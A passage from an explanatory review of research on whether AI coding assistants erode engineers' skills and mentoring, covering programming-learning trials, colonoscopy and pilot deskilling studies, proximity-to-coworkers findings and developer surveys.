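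The gate blocked any AI insertion longer than about a line of code until the participant explained how the code worked. GPT-4o scored the explanation from 1 to 5. Describing only what happens when a user clicks a button would get a 1. Passing required at least a 3, which meant explaining how the parts of the code interact to produce that result. Participants who scored lower got a few guiding questions and had to try again.

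Both AI groups' programs worked better than the hand-written ones, and the gate made no detectable difference to this (p = .64). Everyone then had 30 minutes to do a maintenance task without AI. Of those who had used AI freely, 77% failed, compared with 39% of those who had faced the gate. If the three groups were the same size, about 20 of the 26 people who had used AI freely failed, compared with about 10 of the 26 who had faced the gate.

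This is a striking difference for a simple change, but the trial can't show which part of the gate helped. It might have been the explaining, GPT-4o's questions, or the extra time people spent looking at the code. The tasks also involved a single course-scheduling program, so the gate may have made people more familiar with that program without making them better at React in general. That familiarity would still be useful to a company that wants engineers to understand the code they are responsible for.

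Other researchers have tried to improve the questions people ask. In *HelpCoach*, Jin, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied 44 students on a web programming course and found that fewer than a quarter of their questions to a chatbot named both the idea they needed help with and the kind of help they wanted. A student who only asks how to finish a task is likely to get a finished solution. The researchers then built a tool that detects vague questions and asks the student to revise them before sending, for instance by requesting a small example of one idea instead of a solution. The tool intervenes less as the student's questions improve.

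In one study, 40 students all had a chatbot and a lesson on asking for help, and half also had a tool that gave them reminders as they worked. A week later, the students with the tool remembered much more than the others (d = 1.10). With only 20 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be between about 0.4 and 1.8. The result suggests that reminders during the work help more than advice beforehand, which may be why written guidance has a mixed record.

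*AI Cosmos* (2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 54 people learning to program to one of three tools built on the same model: an ordinary assistant, an AI teacher that would not give complete solutions, or a similar teacher combined with a workbench where learners could write, run and debug code. The group with the workbench improved most, among both weaker and stronger learners, so withholding answers was not the most effective approach on its own. This fits Shen and Tamkin's view that people learn by dealing with their own errors, though each group had fewer than 20 people.

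It is less clear how much these methods slow people down. Sankaranarayanan reports no significant loss of productivity from the gate, but writing explanations takes time, and an experienced engineer who accepts dozens of changes a day would notice the delay more than a beginner in a two-hour session. Jin and colleagues' tool adds a step only when a question is vague. But today's agents have made delegation much faster, so people probably forgo more work when they stop to learn, even if the methods take no longer than before.

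### Learning while an agent works

An experiment by Balepur and colleagues shows how hard it may be to learn from an agent's code just by reading it. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web game similar to tic-tac-toe. Half, chosen at random, had an agent that edited their files. The others had a chatbot that gave at most five lines of general-purpose code at a time, so they had to write most of the program themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1. The researchers didn't tell the students that they would later have to answer questions about their code.

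The students with the agent understood their programs much less well (d > 0.80), even though they could inspect every change and read a summary of what the agent had done. One of them commented, "I didn't have to think at all." Those who approved changes file by file scored 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for those who let changes through automatically. But only seven students reviewed changes this way, and they knew more about web programming to begin with. They still understood their code less well than the average student who had written their own.

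The agent also hid differences in skill. Among students using the chatbot, those who knew more about web programming built better games. Among those using the agent, beginners built games about as good as those of more knowledgeable students but understood their code less well. A manager who looked only at the finished games would have had trouble telling who could maintain them.

The trial had no group without AI because the researchers thought it would be too hard to stop people from using it. It compared an agent with a deliberately limited assistant, which may have taught people more than working alone would have.

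*Agents That Teach* describes SHIELD, a tool designed by developers at the consulting firm Accenture to teach engineers while they use agents. The prototype works alongside Claude Code and records what the agent changed, why, and which alternatives it considered. It then looks for ideas the engineer may not know. In one example, an agent fixes a payment system that retries failed messages at regular intervals. The new code waits longer after each failure and adds a random delay, so that the messages don't all retry at once. SHIELD prompts the engineer to explain why this works and offers a short lesson if the answer is incomplete. It later checks whether the engineer has understood.

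Unlike the explanation gate, SHIELD doesn't interrupt engineers but keeps its questions in a queue until they choose to answer. This makes it more tolerable at work but also easier to ignore, especially for someone with a deadline. Its designers have not yet tested whether people learn anything from it. A useful trial would randomly assign engineers to SHIELD, the explanation gate or neither, and test them on a different program several weeks later.

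None of the experiments described here followed engineers in their normal jobs, where they might use the same system for years and have colleagues to ask. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of patent lawyers by Autor and colleagues (2026), in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unassisted work of senior lawyers but not of junior ones. Lehmann and colleagues similarly found that AI helped students who already knew more and harmed those who knew less. Experienced people may be better at noticing what is new or clever in an AI's work. But programming may be different, because in Shen and Tamkin's trial people at every level of experience scored higher without AI.

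### The main experiments compared

In this table, the first figure in each pair is for people with AI and the second is for people without it, unless the entry says otherwise. "SD" means standard deviations.

| Study | People and task | AI model | Result while using AI | Later result without AI | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 programmers, new Python library | GPT-4o | 23 vs 25 minutes, possibly chance | 4.15 points lower out of 27 | None |
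| Bergh and Vassar | 55 students, C | GPT-4.5 | 89% vs 69% | 41% vs 53%, then 39% vs 52% | None, then 48 hours |
| Kazemitabaar and colleagues | 69 children and teenagers, Python | Codex | 1.67 SD higher | 61.3% vs 62.9%, then 0.41 SD higher (marginal) | None, then one week |
| Lehmann and colleagues, no pasting | 107 students, Python | GPT-3.5 | 16.3 vs 15.1 exercises | Improved by 5.4 vs 4.8 questions | None |
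| Lehmann and colleagues, pasting allowed | 69 students, Python | GPT-3.5 | 18.0 vs 14.3 exercises | Improved by 5.0 vs 4.2 questions | None |
| Balepur and colleagues | 54 students, web game | GPT-4.1 | Agent faster and more accurate than limited chatbot | Agent users understood less (d > 0.80) | None |
| Sankaranarayanan | 78 novices, React | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Programs equally good with and without gate | 39% failed with gate, 77% with unrestricted AI | Same session |
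| Jin and colleagues | 40 students, web programming | Chatbot for everyone | More specific questions with the tool | Better memory with the tool (d = 1.10) | One week |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 students, unfamiliar subject | GPT-4o | Essays 0.34 SD better | 7.2 points higher, then 3.9 | None, then one week |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | 585 adults, fractions | GPT-5 | Solved more problems | 71% vs 77% | None |
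| Bastani and colleagues | About 1,000 school students, mathematics | GPT-4, unrestricted | 48% better | 17% worse | Exam after practice |

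## Do experienced people lose skills they already have?

Most people in these experiments were learning something new, so the results can't show whether experienced engineers get worse at things they could already do. Finding out would require testing engineers without AI, a year or more apart, and comparing those who rely on AI with those who keep practising without it.

In an invented example, each engineer looks for 20 planted faults in an unfamiliar program, then does the same with a different program a year later. Those who use AI find 14 faults the first time and 11 the second, while those who keep practising without it find 14 and then 13. The second program may have been slightly harder, which would explain the second group's one-fault drop. If so, relying on AI would account for only two faults of the AI users' three-fault drop.

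None of the trials described so far includes a test like this. METR timed ten of the same experienced developers on unassisted tasks in early and late 2025, but the tasks were different and METR wasn't looking for a loss of skill. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), a *Nature* news article, reports evidence that AI is eroding skills in computer science, but that evidence is Shen and Tamkin's trial of people learning a new library. How much skill engineers lose over years of using AI is therefore still unknown.

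The question is also getting harder to answer, because most engineers already use agents every week and few can still be tested before they start. Researchers could instead ask a random half of a company's engineers to work without AI one day a week, then test everyone after six months. If the engineers who practised did better, the result would show that regular practice matters, but not how much skill they had lost beforehand.

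### A fall in detection at four Polish clinics

The closest measured case comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. As in code review, an expert searches a lot of normal material for a few faults and may never find out what they missed.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that began using AI in late 2021. The AI marked suspected growths on the doctor's screen. It switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

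The researchers compared unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with those from the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 procedures before and 22.4% of the 648 after. The true fall could plausibly be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

On days when the AI was on, the detection rate was 25.3%. A hospital that compared only days with and without AI would conclude that AI had raised detection by about three points, although the doctors had done at least as well before they had it. The same problem could affect trials of coding tools. If developers who are used to AI have become slower without it, an experiment that compares their work with and without AI will count some of that lost skill as a benefit of AI.

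### Was it the AI?

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. The clinics saw many more patients after Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, because they could take more people from their waiting lists. They did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took.

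The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find. They were slightly younger, and adenomas are much more common in people over 60. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, and the fall remained. But they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy, so they couldn't fully adjust for differences between the two groups.

By a rough calculation, five of the 19 doctors, all women, also account for about two-thirds of the overall decline. The rate fell by 15.1 points among the five women and by 2.9 among the 14 men, and the men's fall could easily be chance. The women started with a much higher rate than the men (37.5% versus 25.2%), and both groups ended at 22.4%. Some of the women's fall may be a return to normal after an unusually good period.

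Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time to forget something practised for decades, especially for doctors who still did about half of their colonoscopies without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. If so, the doctors may need only a reminder to look carefully, rather than the retraining they would need if they could no longer recognise an adenoma.

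In a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may have moved their attention to other parts of the job, such as making sure they see the whole bowel lining. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it safe only if hospitals preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI fails. The colonoscopy study didn't measure those other parts of the job, so it can't show whether doctors got better at them. In a reply, three of the study's researchers described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials.

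### Later studies found no decline

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted procedures in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 mm or more, a different measure from the Polish one. The two studies' percentages are therefore comparable only within each row of this table:

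| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The unassisted rate did not change by more than chance could explain in either Norwegian group. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall to about 23%, a rise to about 31%, or anything in between. A modest loss is still possible, but one as large as the Polish estimate is unlikely.

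The two results don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors switched back and forth between AI and unassisted work, while the Norwegians had stopped using AI by the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once the AI is gone. They didn't test doctors without AI during the middle phase, so they can't tell whether the doctors recovered a skill or never lost it. AI also made no detectable difference to the experienced Norwegians while they had it, and if they mostly ignored it, they had little reason to get worse.

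In a three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, doctors kept getting better at finding polyps without AI, particularly those who were already good at it, according to a letter about the study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026). Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI, which could hide a loss of skill.

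The colonoscopy studies therefore show that experts may do worse without AI soon after they start using it, but not that this usually happens or lasts. The AI also did much less than a coding agent does. It marked areas on a screen, and the doctor still did the examination.

### What pilots kept and what they lost

Pilots have relied on automation for much longer. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a NASA flight simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying, most of it in highly automated aircraft. The researchers switched off different automatic systems and recorded the pilots' mistakes.

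The pilots could still fly by hand, although only two of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised without the autopilot or the display that tells pilots how to steer. When the researchers took both away during the arrival phase, the pilots went off course on only one of 48 assignments. They were sometimes rusty at holding speed and altitude but made few serious errors.

The pilots did much worse at navigating without the flight computer, which none of them practised. Fifteen of the 16 could still operate the old radio navigation equipment. But seven misjudged the point at which to abandon a landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error. Most of the serious mistakes came from failing to check where the aircraft was and what had to happen next.

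The researchers also secretly broke some instruments and disabled the warnings. Pilots who noticed a problem couldn't always work out what to do about it. When an altimeter gave false readings, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 checked it against the other altimeters. Twelve followed the faulty reading until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude.

Casner and colleagues tested the pilots only once, so they can't show how much any pilot had declined. The pilots had all trained in the old way of navigating, so some loss is likely, but some of them may never have been very good at it. An older experiment, which Casner and colleagues summarise, is better evidence of decline. Mengelkoch and colleagues (1971) trained pilots until they were proficient, stopped them flying for four months and then tested them again. The pilots' handling of the controls had declined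 surprisingly little, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of steps, doing mental calculations and recognising abnormal situations.

### Why reasoning may fade faster than movement

*Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* (Macnamara, Berber and colleagues, 2024) reviews research showing that skills that demand a lot of thought generally fade faster than physical ones. With enough practice, people can make a movement automatically, without recalling how. Navigating a plane never becomes automatic in the same way, because every flight is different. The pilot has to recall the relevant facts, keep the aircraft's position in mind and plan the next step, all at once.

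Programming involves very little physical skill. Debugging, code reading and conceptual understanding are more like navigating than steering, so they may fade quickly. Routine code that an engineer has typed hundreds of times is probably the closest thing to steering. An engineer who can still write a familiar loop without thinking may conclude that they have lost nothing, even if they have got worse at tracing a fault through five files.

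This comparison with pilots is only suggestive, and some coding skills may decline more than others. Debugging may be more at risk than code reading, which engineers still practise when they review an agent's work.

Macnamara and colleagues expect AI assistants to erode skills more than older automation does, because AI assistants also take over some of the judgement. An autopilot follows fixed rules and hands control back when conditions fall outside its limits. Their prediction is plausible, but they presented no new data and said they knew of no research on how AI assistants affect users' skills. The senior patent lawyers in Autor and colleagues' study are a counterexample, since their unassisted work improved.

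### Why people may not notice

Macnamara and colleagues also explain why experts may not notice that they are getting worse. A surgeon who takes two years off knows they are out of practice, but one who operates every week with an AI assistant sees the operations go well and assumes their own skill is intact, even if the AI now makes decisions the surgeon used to make.

The same could happen to an engineer who fixes bugs every day with an agent. The fixes work and colleagues are pleased, but these results show only what the engineer and the agent can do together. The engineer would notice a decline in their own skills only by working without the agent, which they have little reason to do.

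Lenharo describes a group of accountants who had used an automated system, which didn't involve AI, for more than ten years. When it was taken away, researchers found that the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, even though they had worked as accountants the whole time.

### What developers say about skill loss

Developers talk about losing skills. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) analysed 1,154 posts from Reddit and Hacker News and made "skill atrophy" one of its 15 categories. One poster complained that many developers let AI do their jobs and "slowly let their brains rot away".

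These posts show that some developers are worried, but not how common the problem is. Baltes and colleagues found the discussions by searching for "ai slop", an insulting term for low-quality AI output, so they were bound to find people who disliked it. They also left out a thread about using AI successfully because it didn't treat slop as a problem. The posts they quote on skill atrophy are about other developers or the whole profession, whereas Anthropic's engineers were talking about their own skills.

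First-hand accounts aren't reliable either. If Macnamara and colleagues are right, the people who have lost the most skill may not know it. Others may think they have lost a skill when they are only unfamiliar with a program an agent wrote, or now find manual work tedious. The developers in METR's first trial misjudged their own speed, and judging a change in debugging skill over two years is probably harder.

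### Would the skills come back in time?

Some engineers accept that their skills are fading but expect to recover them if they need to. They are probably right that relearning would be quicker than learning from scratch. In the 1880s, the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of meaningless syllables and found that he could relearn a forgotten list faster than he had first learned it. But memorising syllables is very different from debugging, so his results don't show whether an engineer who is out of practice would need an afternoon or several months to relearn it.

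Quick relearning would help most when people know they need the skill. If an engineer's AI tools stop working for a week, the engineer will know at once that they have to work by hand, and can start slowly or ask for help. Even an engineer who spots a strange result in a program usually has time to look things up, unlike the pilots with the broken altimeter.

A reviewer who overlooks a fault gets no such prompt. In the online shop example, a reviewer who no longer thinks to check whether `refund_customer` is asynchronous will approve the three lines because they look sensible. The reviewer could relearn how `await` works in ten minutes, but has no reason to think they need to.

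Suppose a reviewer checks code that contains one serious fault a week, and the share they catch has fallen from 80% to 60%. Over 50 weeks, they will miss 20 faults instead of 10. Even if two weeks of practice would fully restore their skill, they will miss those ten extra faults unless they find out that it has declined. Customer complaints may eventually reveal the decline, but a complaint about a missing refund doesn't show why the reviewer missed the fault.

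Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals separately measure doctors' performance with and without AI, and schedule regular work or simulations with the AI switched off. A software company could do the same by occasionally planting bugs in code and asking engineers to review it without AI. If an engineer's score fell, the company would know before a customer did, and the engineer would have time to relearn the skill.

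## Are junior engineers getting less teaching from senior ones?

An experienced colleague who regularly reads an engineer's code will often notice skill gaps that the engineer may miss, and junior engineers get much of their teaching this way. LeadDev's *Do junior devs still have a path to senior roles* (2025) reports that 38% of respondents to its survey agreed that AI had reduced the direct mentoring juniors get from seniors. The survey recorded opinions, and the best measurements of mentorship come mostly from before AI assistants were common, so they are more useful for showing what juniors could lose than how much mentoring has already declined.

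### What juniors gain from sitting near their team

Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2023), in *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, studied software engineers at a large online retailer between 2019 and 2024. On average, the engineers were 29 and had been at the company for 1.4 years, so many were still learning the job. Some teams sat together, while others had members in two buildings a ten-minute walk apart. All the teams reviewed code online. In 70% of reviews, the reviewer had been at the company longer than the person who wrote the code.

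Before the offices closed in 2020, engineers whose whole team sat together got 23.9% more comments on each change they submitted than engineers whose team didn't. Once everyone worked from home, the gap narrowed to 7.1%. Most of the difference probably came from sitting together, because teams that needed more feedback in the office would have still needed it at home. After allowing for differences between individual engineers, Emanuel and colleagues estimate that being near teammates increased feedback by 18.3%, or about 1.5 comments per change.

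Those comments included substantive feedback. The researchers had outside engineers rate a sample of 5,377 comments, then trained an algorithm to predict the ratings of the rest. When teams stopped sitting together, the number of comments with good predicted ratings fell by 21–23%, more than the number of comments overall.

Inexperienced engineers gained the most feedback from sitting near their team. Young engineers got about 2.5 extra comments per change, and newer staff got about two. Women got 3.7 extra comments, compared with one for men. Engineers who were neither young nor new to the company got no detectable increase.

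The feedback seems to have had a lasting effect. While everyone worked from home and got similar amounts of feedback, engineers who had previously sat with their team were 3.1 percentage points less likely to introduce a bug than others of similar age and experience. The more months they had sat with their team, the better their code was.

Even small obstacles to meeting in person reduced feedback. Engineers whose teammates were a ten-minute walk away got no more comments than engineers whose teammates were in other states. When just one teammate was in another building, the teammates who still sat together gave each other 14.5% less feedback, probably because the whole team had moved its meetings online.

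If a ten-minute walk can stop some conversations between junior engineers and their colleagues, an AI assistant in the junior's own editor could stop more. Unlike distance, the assistant answers the question that the junior would have asked a colleague.

Some of the evidence comes from after AI assistants arrived. In 2023, the retailer told its engineers to come in three days a week. Those with local teammates then became 1.4 percentage points less likely to introduce bugs than those with distant teammates. That year, 44% of developers were using AI tools, according to Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026), a review of its annual surveys. Being near teammates therefore still seemed useful, although Emanuel and colleagues don't report how many of the retailer's engineers used AI, and the assistants of 2023 did far less than today's.

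### What teaching costs senior engineers

Senior engineers wrote less code when they sat near their team. Before the offices closed, they contributed 0.76 fewer changes a month to the company's main program than seniors on split teams, when the average engineer contributed about two. This probably overstates how much less they wrote, because it leaves out their work on other programs. Across all the company's programs, engineers with local teammates wrote 11.7% fewer changes after the 2023 return to the office, with the drop mainly among experienced staff.

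When the researchers presented these results at the company, one senior engineer called them "a punch in the gut". She had felt more productive at home but worried that this was because she was mentoring less.

The company also didn't keep all the benefits of the teaching. By the end of the office closures, almost a quarter of the engineers from teams that had sat together had left for better jobs, compared with a sixth of those from split teams. Emanuel and colleagues argue that companies therefore have too little reason to reward mentoring, which then depends partly on whether colleagues like each other enough to help.

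AI could reduce or increase the amount of work senior engineers give up to teach juniors. If juniors take routine questions to an assistant, seniors get some of their time back. But if agents let a senior engineer produce twice as much in an hour, each hour spent teaching means twice as much lost output. Managers who see seniors as directing a dozen agents may be especially reluctant to have them spend an afternoon helping a junior find one bug.

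### Has AI changed how developers work together?

The largest study of this question, *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024), followed maintainers of popular open-source projects from July 2022 to July 2024. It examined the early, autocomplete version of GitHub Copilot, which ran on a model from OpenAI's GPT-3 series. GitHub used a secret ranking of projects to decide which maintainers got Copilot free. Maintainers just above and just below the cut-off should otherwise have been much alike, so the researchers could compare them almost as if access had been random. GitHub helped fund the study and employed one of the researchers.

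Free access to an AI coding assistant raised coding from about 44% to 49% of developers' recorded activity. Project management, which covers discussing problems that users report, planning, and reviewing other people's code, fell from about 40% to 30%. Developers with free access also added more code directly and submitted slightly fewer pull requests, so colleagues had fewer occasions to comment on their code.

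Hoffmann and colleagues infer from the change that developers sought less help from other people, but activity logs don't record why a conversation didn't happen. Maintainers are usually the people who answer questions, so the change could reflect either experts giving less help or learners asking for less.

The ten-point fall is also suspiciously large. Near the cut-off, about 10% of developers without free access ever used Copilot, compared with about 16% of those with it. Suppose that all of the 16% had given up project management completely, starting from the average share of 40%. The group's average would have fallen by:

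$$0.16 \times 40 \approx 6.4 \text{ percentage points}$$

Copilot's direct effect on its users could therefore explain the whole fall only if those users had been doing much more project management than average. The two groups may have differed in some other way. The study is reasonable evidence that AI can lead people to work alone more, but poor evidence of how much more.

Chen and Stratton found in recent company records that reviewers left more comments after firms adopted coding agents, but the increase doesn't necessarily mean that juniors are getting more teaching. A comment is weaker evidence of teaching now than it was at the retailer in 2019, when a junior who had written the code had to understand a comment to act on it. Today the junior can paste the comment into an agent, which fixes the code without the junior learning anything. To measure teaching, a company would have to check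 whether juniors can explain the corrections, rather than count the comments.

### What developers say

*'AI is changing what it means to be a software developer'* (Hale, TechRadar, November 2026) reported that junior workers were scared for their long-term careers. The story appears to be based on a survey by the technology consultancy Adaptavist. The survey covered 1,000 developers, not only juniors, in the UK, the US, Germany, Spain and the Netherlands.

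*‘Organizations need to help developers grow alongside the technology’* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that three in ten respondents said AI was already harming their career progression, and nearly half thought it was making software development a less attractive career. They mentioned a lack of hands-on learning, but also the time it takes to verify AI's work and a squeeze on mid-career developers. The figures therefore show that many developers are worried about their careers, but they don't measure how many have lost a mentor.

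The survey's findings about management may matter more for mentorship. *Developers say AI use is driven by management pressure* (Sugue, 2026) reports that 58% of respondents said AI use was becoming a formal measure of performance, and 52% said they used AI more than necessary to meet their employer's expectations. This pressure gives junior engineers a reason to ask AI even when a colleague would give a better answer. Some of the lost conversations may therefore be due to company targets rather than to the tools themselves, and managers could change those targets quickly.

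Juniors and seniors disagree about how well juniors are doing. *Senior developers doubt juniors' AI coding readiness* (Salivio, 2026) reports on a 2026 survey of 1,059 junior and 510 senior developers by BairesDev, a software outsourcing company. Only 16% of the seniors said that juniors fully understand the code they generate with AI. Another 57% thought juniors had a partial understanding of it, and 23% thought they seldom understood it. Juniors were more confident about their own progress.

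The seniors may be right, since people in several of the experiments understood their code less well when they wrote it with AI. But experienced workers have long found fault with beginners, and the survey didn't include the same question about code that juniors wrote by hand ten years ago.

### An answer, a diagnosis and a relationship

Suppose a junior engineer at the online shop asks a senior colleague why a customer never got a refund. The senior replies that the line calling `refund_customer` needs an `await`. The senior learns from the question that the junior doesn't understand asynchronous functions, and may suggest checking two other places where the junior has probably made the same mistake. The conversation also makes it easier for the junior to ask this colleague for help next time.

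#### The answer

AI can already supply most answers of this kind in seconds. It does less well when the answer depends on something nobody wrote down, such as why the shop waits a day before refunding certain cards. Anthropic's staff divide their questions between Claude and colleagues in roughly this way. As companies record more of their decisions where agents can read them, AI should answer more questions that now go to colleagues.

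#### Knowing where the junior is stuck

The retailer's records suggest that seniors use what they know about individual juniors. Newer engineers got more feedback than experienced ones on teams that sat together, but hardly any more when people worked apart, although they presumably still needed it. About half of the extra feedback came from back-and-forth discussion, especially follow-up questions, which can show a reviewer what the author has misunderstood.

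An AI assistant may have more information about a junior's difficulties than any colleague, because it receives every question, including those the junior would be embarrassed to ask a person. Tools designed to teach can use this information to offer a lesson. But senior colleagues don't normally see it, so they can't use it to choose the junior's next project or decide how carefully to review their code.

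Alasdair Allan argued in a conference talk, described in InfoQ's *How Artificial Intelligence Disrupts Engineering Progression* (2026), that AI removes learning opportunities at each stage of a career while letting people perform above their level of experience. A manager who sees only the finished work may not notice that such a person needs more teaching, and may give them more responsibility instead.

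Juniors could choose a few of their AI conversations each week to discuss with a senior. This might work better than having the company send seniors a summary of what juniors ask AI. With a summary, juniors would lose the privacy that makes it easy to ask, and they might stop asking the basic questions that would be most useful for a mentor to see.

#### The working relationship

People who know each other ask for more help. Engineers who sat near their team at the retailer got comments from a wider range of colleagues and asked 48% more follow-up questions in code review. When women lost contact with their teammates, the number of people who gave them feedback on each change fell by 14.7%, while the fall for men was negligible.

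AI doesn't replace junior engineers' relationships with senior ones, because an assistant can't recommend a junior for a promotion or introduce them to the person who runs the payments system. But these relationships could weaken if they depend on the small questions that AI now answers. This doesn't happen everywhere, since about half of the people Anthropic interviewed in 2025 said that collaboration in their team hadn't changed.

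### Why some juniors may learn more from AI

Juniors can't always get good teaching from a colleague, because some seniors are impatient and others work in different time zones. Meri Williams, chief technology officer at the payments company Pleo, told LeadDev that AI can be an "endlessly patient mentor". Williams also said that some senior engineers haven't adopted AI tools, so they can't teach juniors to use them well.

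AI may help most with questions that people would otherwise keep to themselves. The women at the retailer who sought feedback from fewer people when they worked remotely presumably still had questions. They could ask an assistant some of these without being judged. The assistant could also make senior engineers' time more interesting and useful by leaving them the questions that need experience.

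Participants at a retreat held by the consultancy Thoughtworks rejected the idea that AI eliminates the need for junior engineers. According to the retreat's conclusions, quoted by the software developer and blogger Willison (2026), AI gets juniors past the "awkward initial net-negative phase" sooner. This is the period when juniors take up more of their colleagues' time than their work saves. If so, companies should be more willing to hire and train them. But seniors spend some of that time teaching, so a junior who starts producing useful code after two months instead of six may have learned faster or may have been taught less.

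An engineer quoted in the World Economic Forum's *Software developers are the vanguard of how AI is redefining work* (2026) said that AI took him from junior to near-senior JavaScript skills in two months. He may be right, but people can easily mistake what they can do with AI for what they have learned. *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (2025), the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's summary of the Copilot study, reports that developers with free access to Copilot encountered nearly 22% more new programming languages. They worked in those languages, but the study didn't measure how well they knew them.

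None of the trials described earlier randomly assigned junior engineers to learn from either AI or a senior colleague. A useful trial would include a third group that learns from both, since AI might work best as preparation for a conversation with a person. A junior who has already asked AI the basic questions could spend half an hour with a senior discussing why the software works as it does.

### Freelancers, who have no seniors to ask

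Without AI, freelancers would often have no teacher. The number of people in this position may be growing, since Stack Overflow (2026) reports that more of the respondents to its latest survey are freelance or self-employed.

Junior engineers make some use of AI as a teacher. *From Producing to Validating* (Rajpal, 2026) summarises a study by Imteyaz and colleagues, which found that freelancers use AI to plan their learning and explore unfamiliar skills but don't trust it as their main teacher. The freelancers complained that its answers were inconsistent, that it had little context about their situation, and that checking its answers took too long. Beginners have particular trouble checking the answers because they don't yet know enough about the subject.

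Rajpal argues that AI is also taking away the work through which freelancers learn. In an ongoing interview study, freelancers said clients increasingly generate a first version with AI and then hire someone to check and correct it, for less than they used to pay for original work. Freelancers learn mostly through paid jobs, so what they practise depends on what clients will pay for, whereas employees can make up for lost practice through code review and company training.

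This argument is based on interviews, not measurements of skill. It also depends on people learning little from correcting AI's mistakes, which may not be true of programmers. They practice debugging when they find out why an agent's program fails, though a freelancer on a fixed fee has little reason to investigate further than the client requires.

Shen and Tamkin's trial is more relevant to freelancers than to employees, because its participants had no colleague to ask. Those who asked AI for explanations did about as well as people without it, so freelancers who have time to ask questions may not lose anything by using AI. Finding that time is difficult because nobody pays them for it. Rajpal suggests that freelance platforms provide some of the training that employers normally would.

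### What employers have tried

At the University of Manchester, Adrian Harwood runs a department of research software engineers that takes students on year-long placements. Harwood thinks trying to stop them from using AI would be futile. No junior works on a project alone, and senior engineers review juniors' code, including code written with AI. *AI-coding tools could be breaking the junior engineer pipeline* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that seniors point out problems that juniors lack the experience to see. They also teach juniors "how to police the tool" by explaining why some of its choices could cause trouble later.

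Harwood reports no measurements of whether juniors learn more this way. The arrangement is sensible in light of the retailer's results, although sitting near a team differs from sharing a project with a senior. How much juniors learn also depends on how seniors do the reviews. A senior who corrects the code without explaining why protects the program but teaches the junior very little, and a senior with 30 AI-assisted changes to review will be tempted to skip the explanations.

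The retailer's return to the office is a workplace practice with measured results, though the company didn't introduce it in response to AI. In 2022 the company encouraged engineers to come in two days a week, but they averaged only 0.6 days and their code didn't noticeably improve. After the three-day rule in 2023, they averaged 1.9 days. Newer engineers with local teammates became 2.7 percentage points less likely to introduce bugs than similar engineers on scattered teams. Most local teams had everyone in on the same day at least once a month, but almost no scattered teams did. A company that wants juniors to benefit therefore has to bring the whole team in on the same day.

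Other proposals include regular practice without AI and protected time for learning. InfoQ's *How to Develop Software Engineering Skills in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends slowing down to understand how systems work and having seniors coach juniors in how to learn. Participants at the Thoughtworks retreat discussed apprenticeships and job rotations, mainly for mid-level engineers who joined during the hiring boom and may never have learned the fundamentals. The closest experimental evidence comes from students. They remembered more when a tool prompted them to ask better questions, and did better on their own when they had to explain AI's code before accepting it.

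An employer could test scheduled mentoring by randomly assigning half of its junior engineers to spend two hours a week with a senior engineer, finding and fixing faults without AI. It should then compare the two groups' skills and record how much less work the seniors complete, because that is the main drawback. If the company judges those seniors by how much code they produce, they will have a reason to cancel the sessions.

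## How well do people check AI-written code?

Senior engineers who review a junior's AI-written code can teach the junior only about the faults they notice. *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Jahan, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 137 software professionals in Bangladesh, and 89.8% said they always or often verified AI-generated code before using it. But people can check code and still miss its faults. In a recent experiment, programmers did extra checks on 92% of the faulty programs an agent gave them, but fixed the fault in only 39%.

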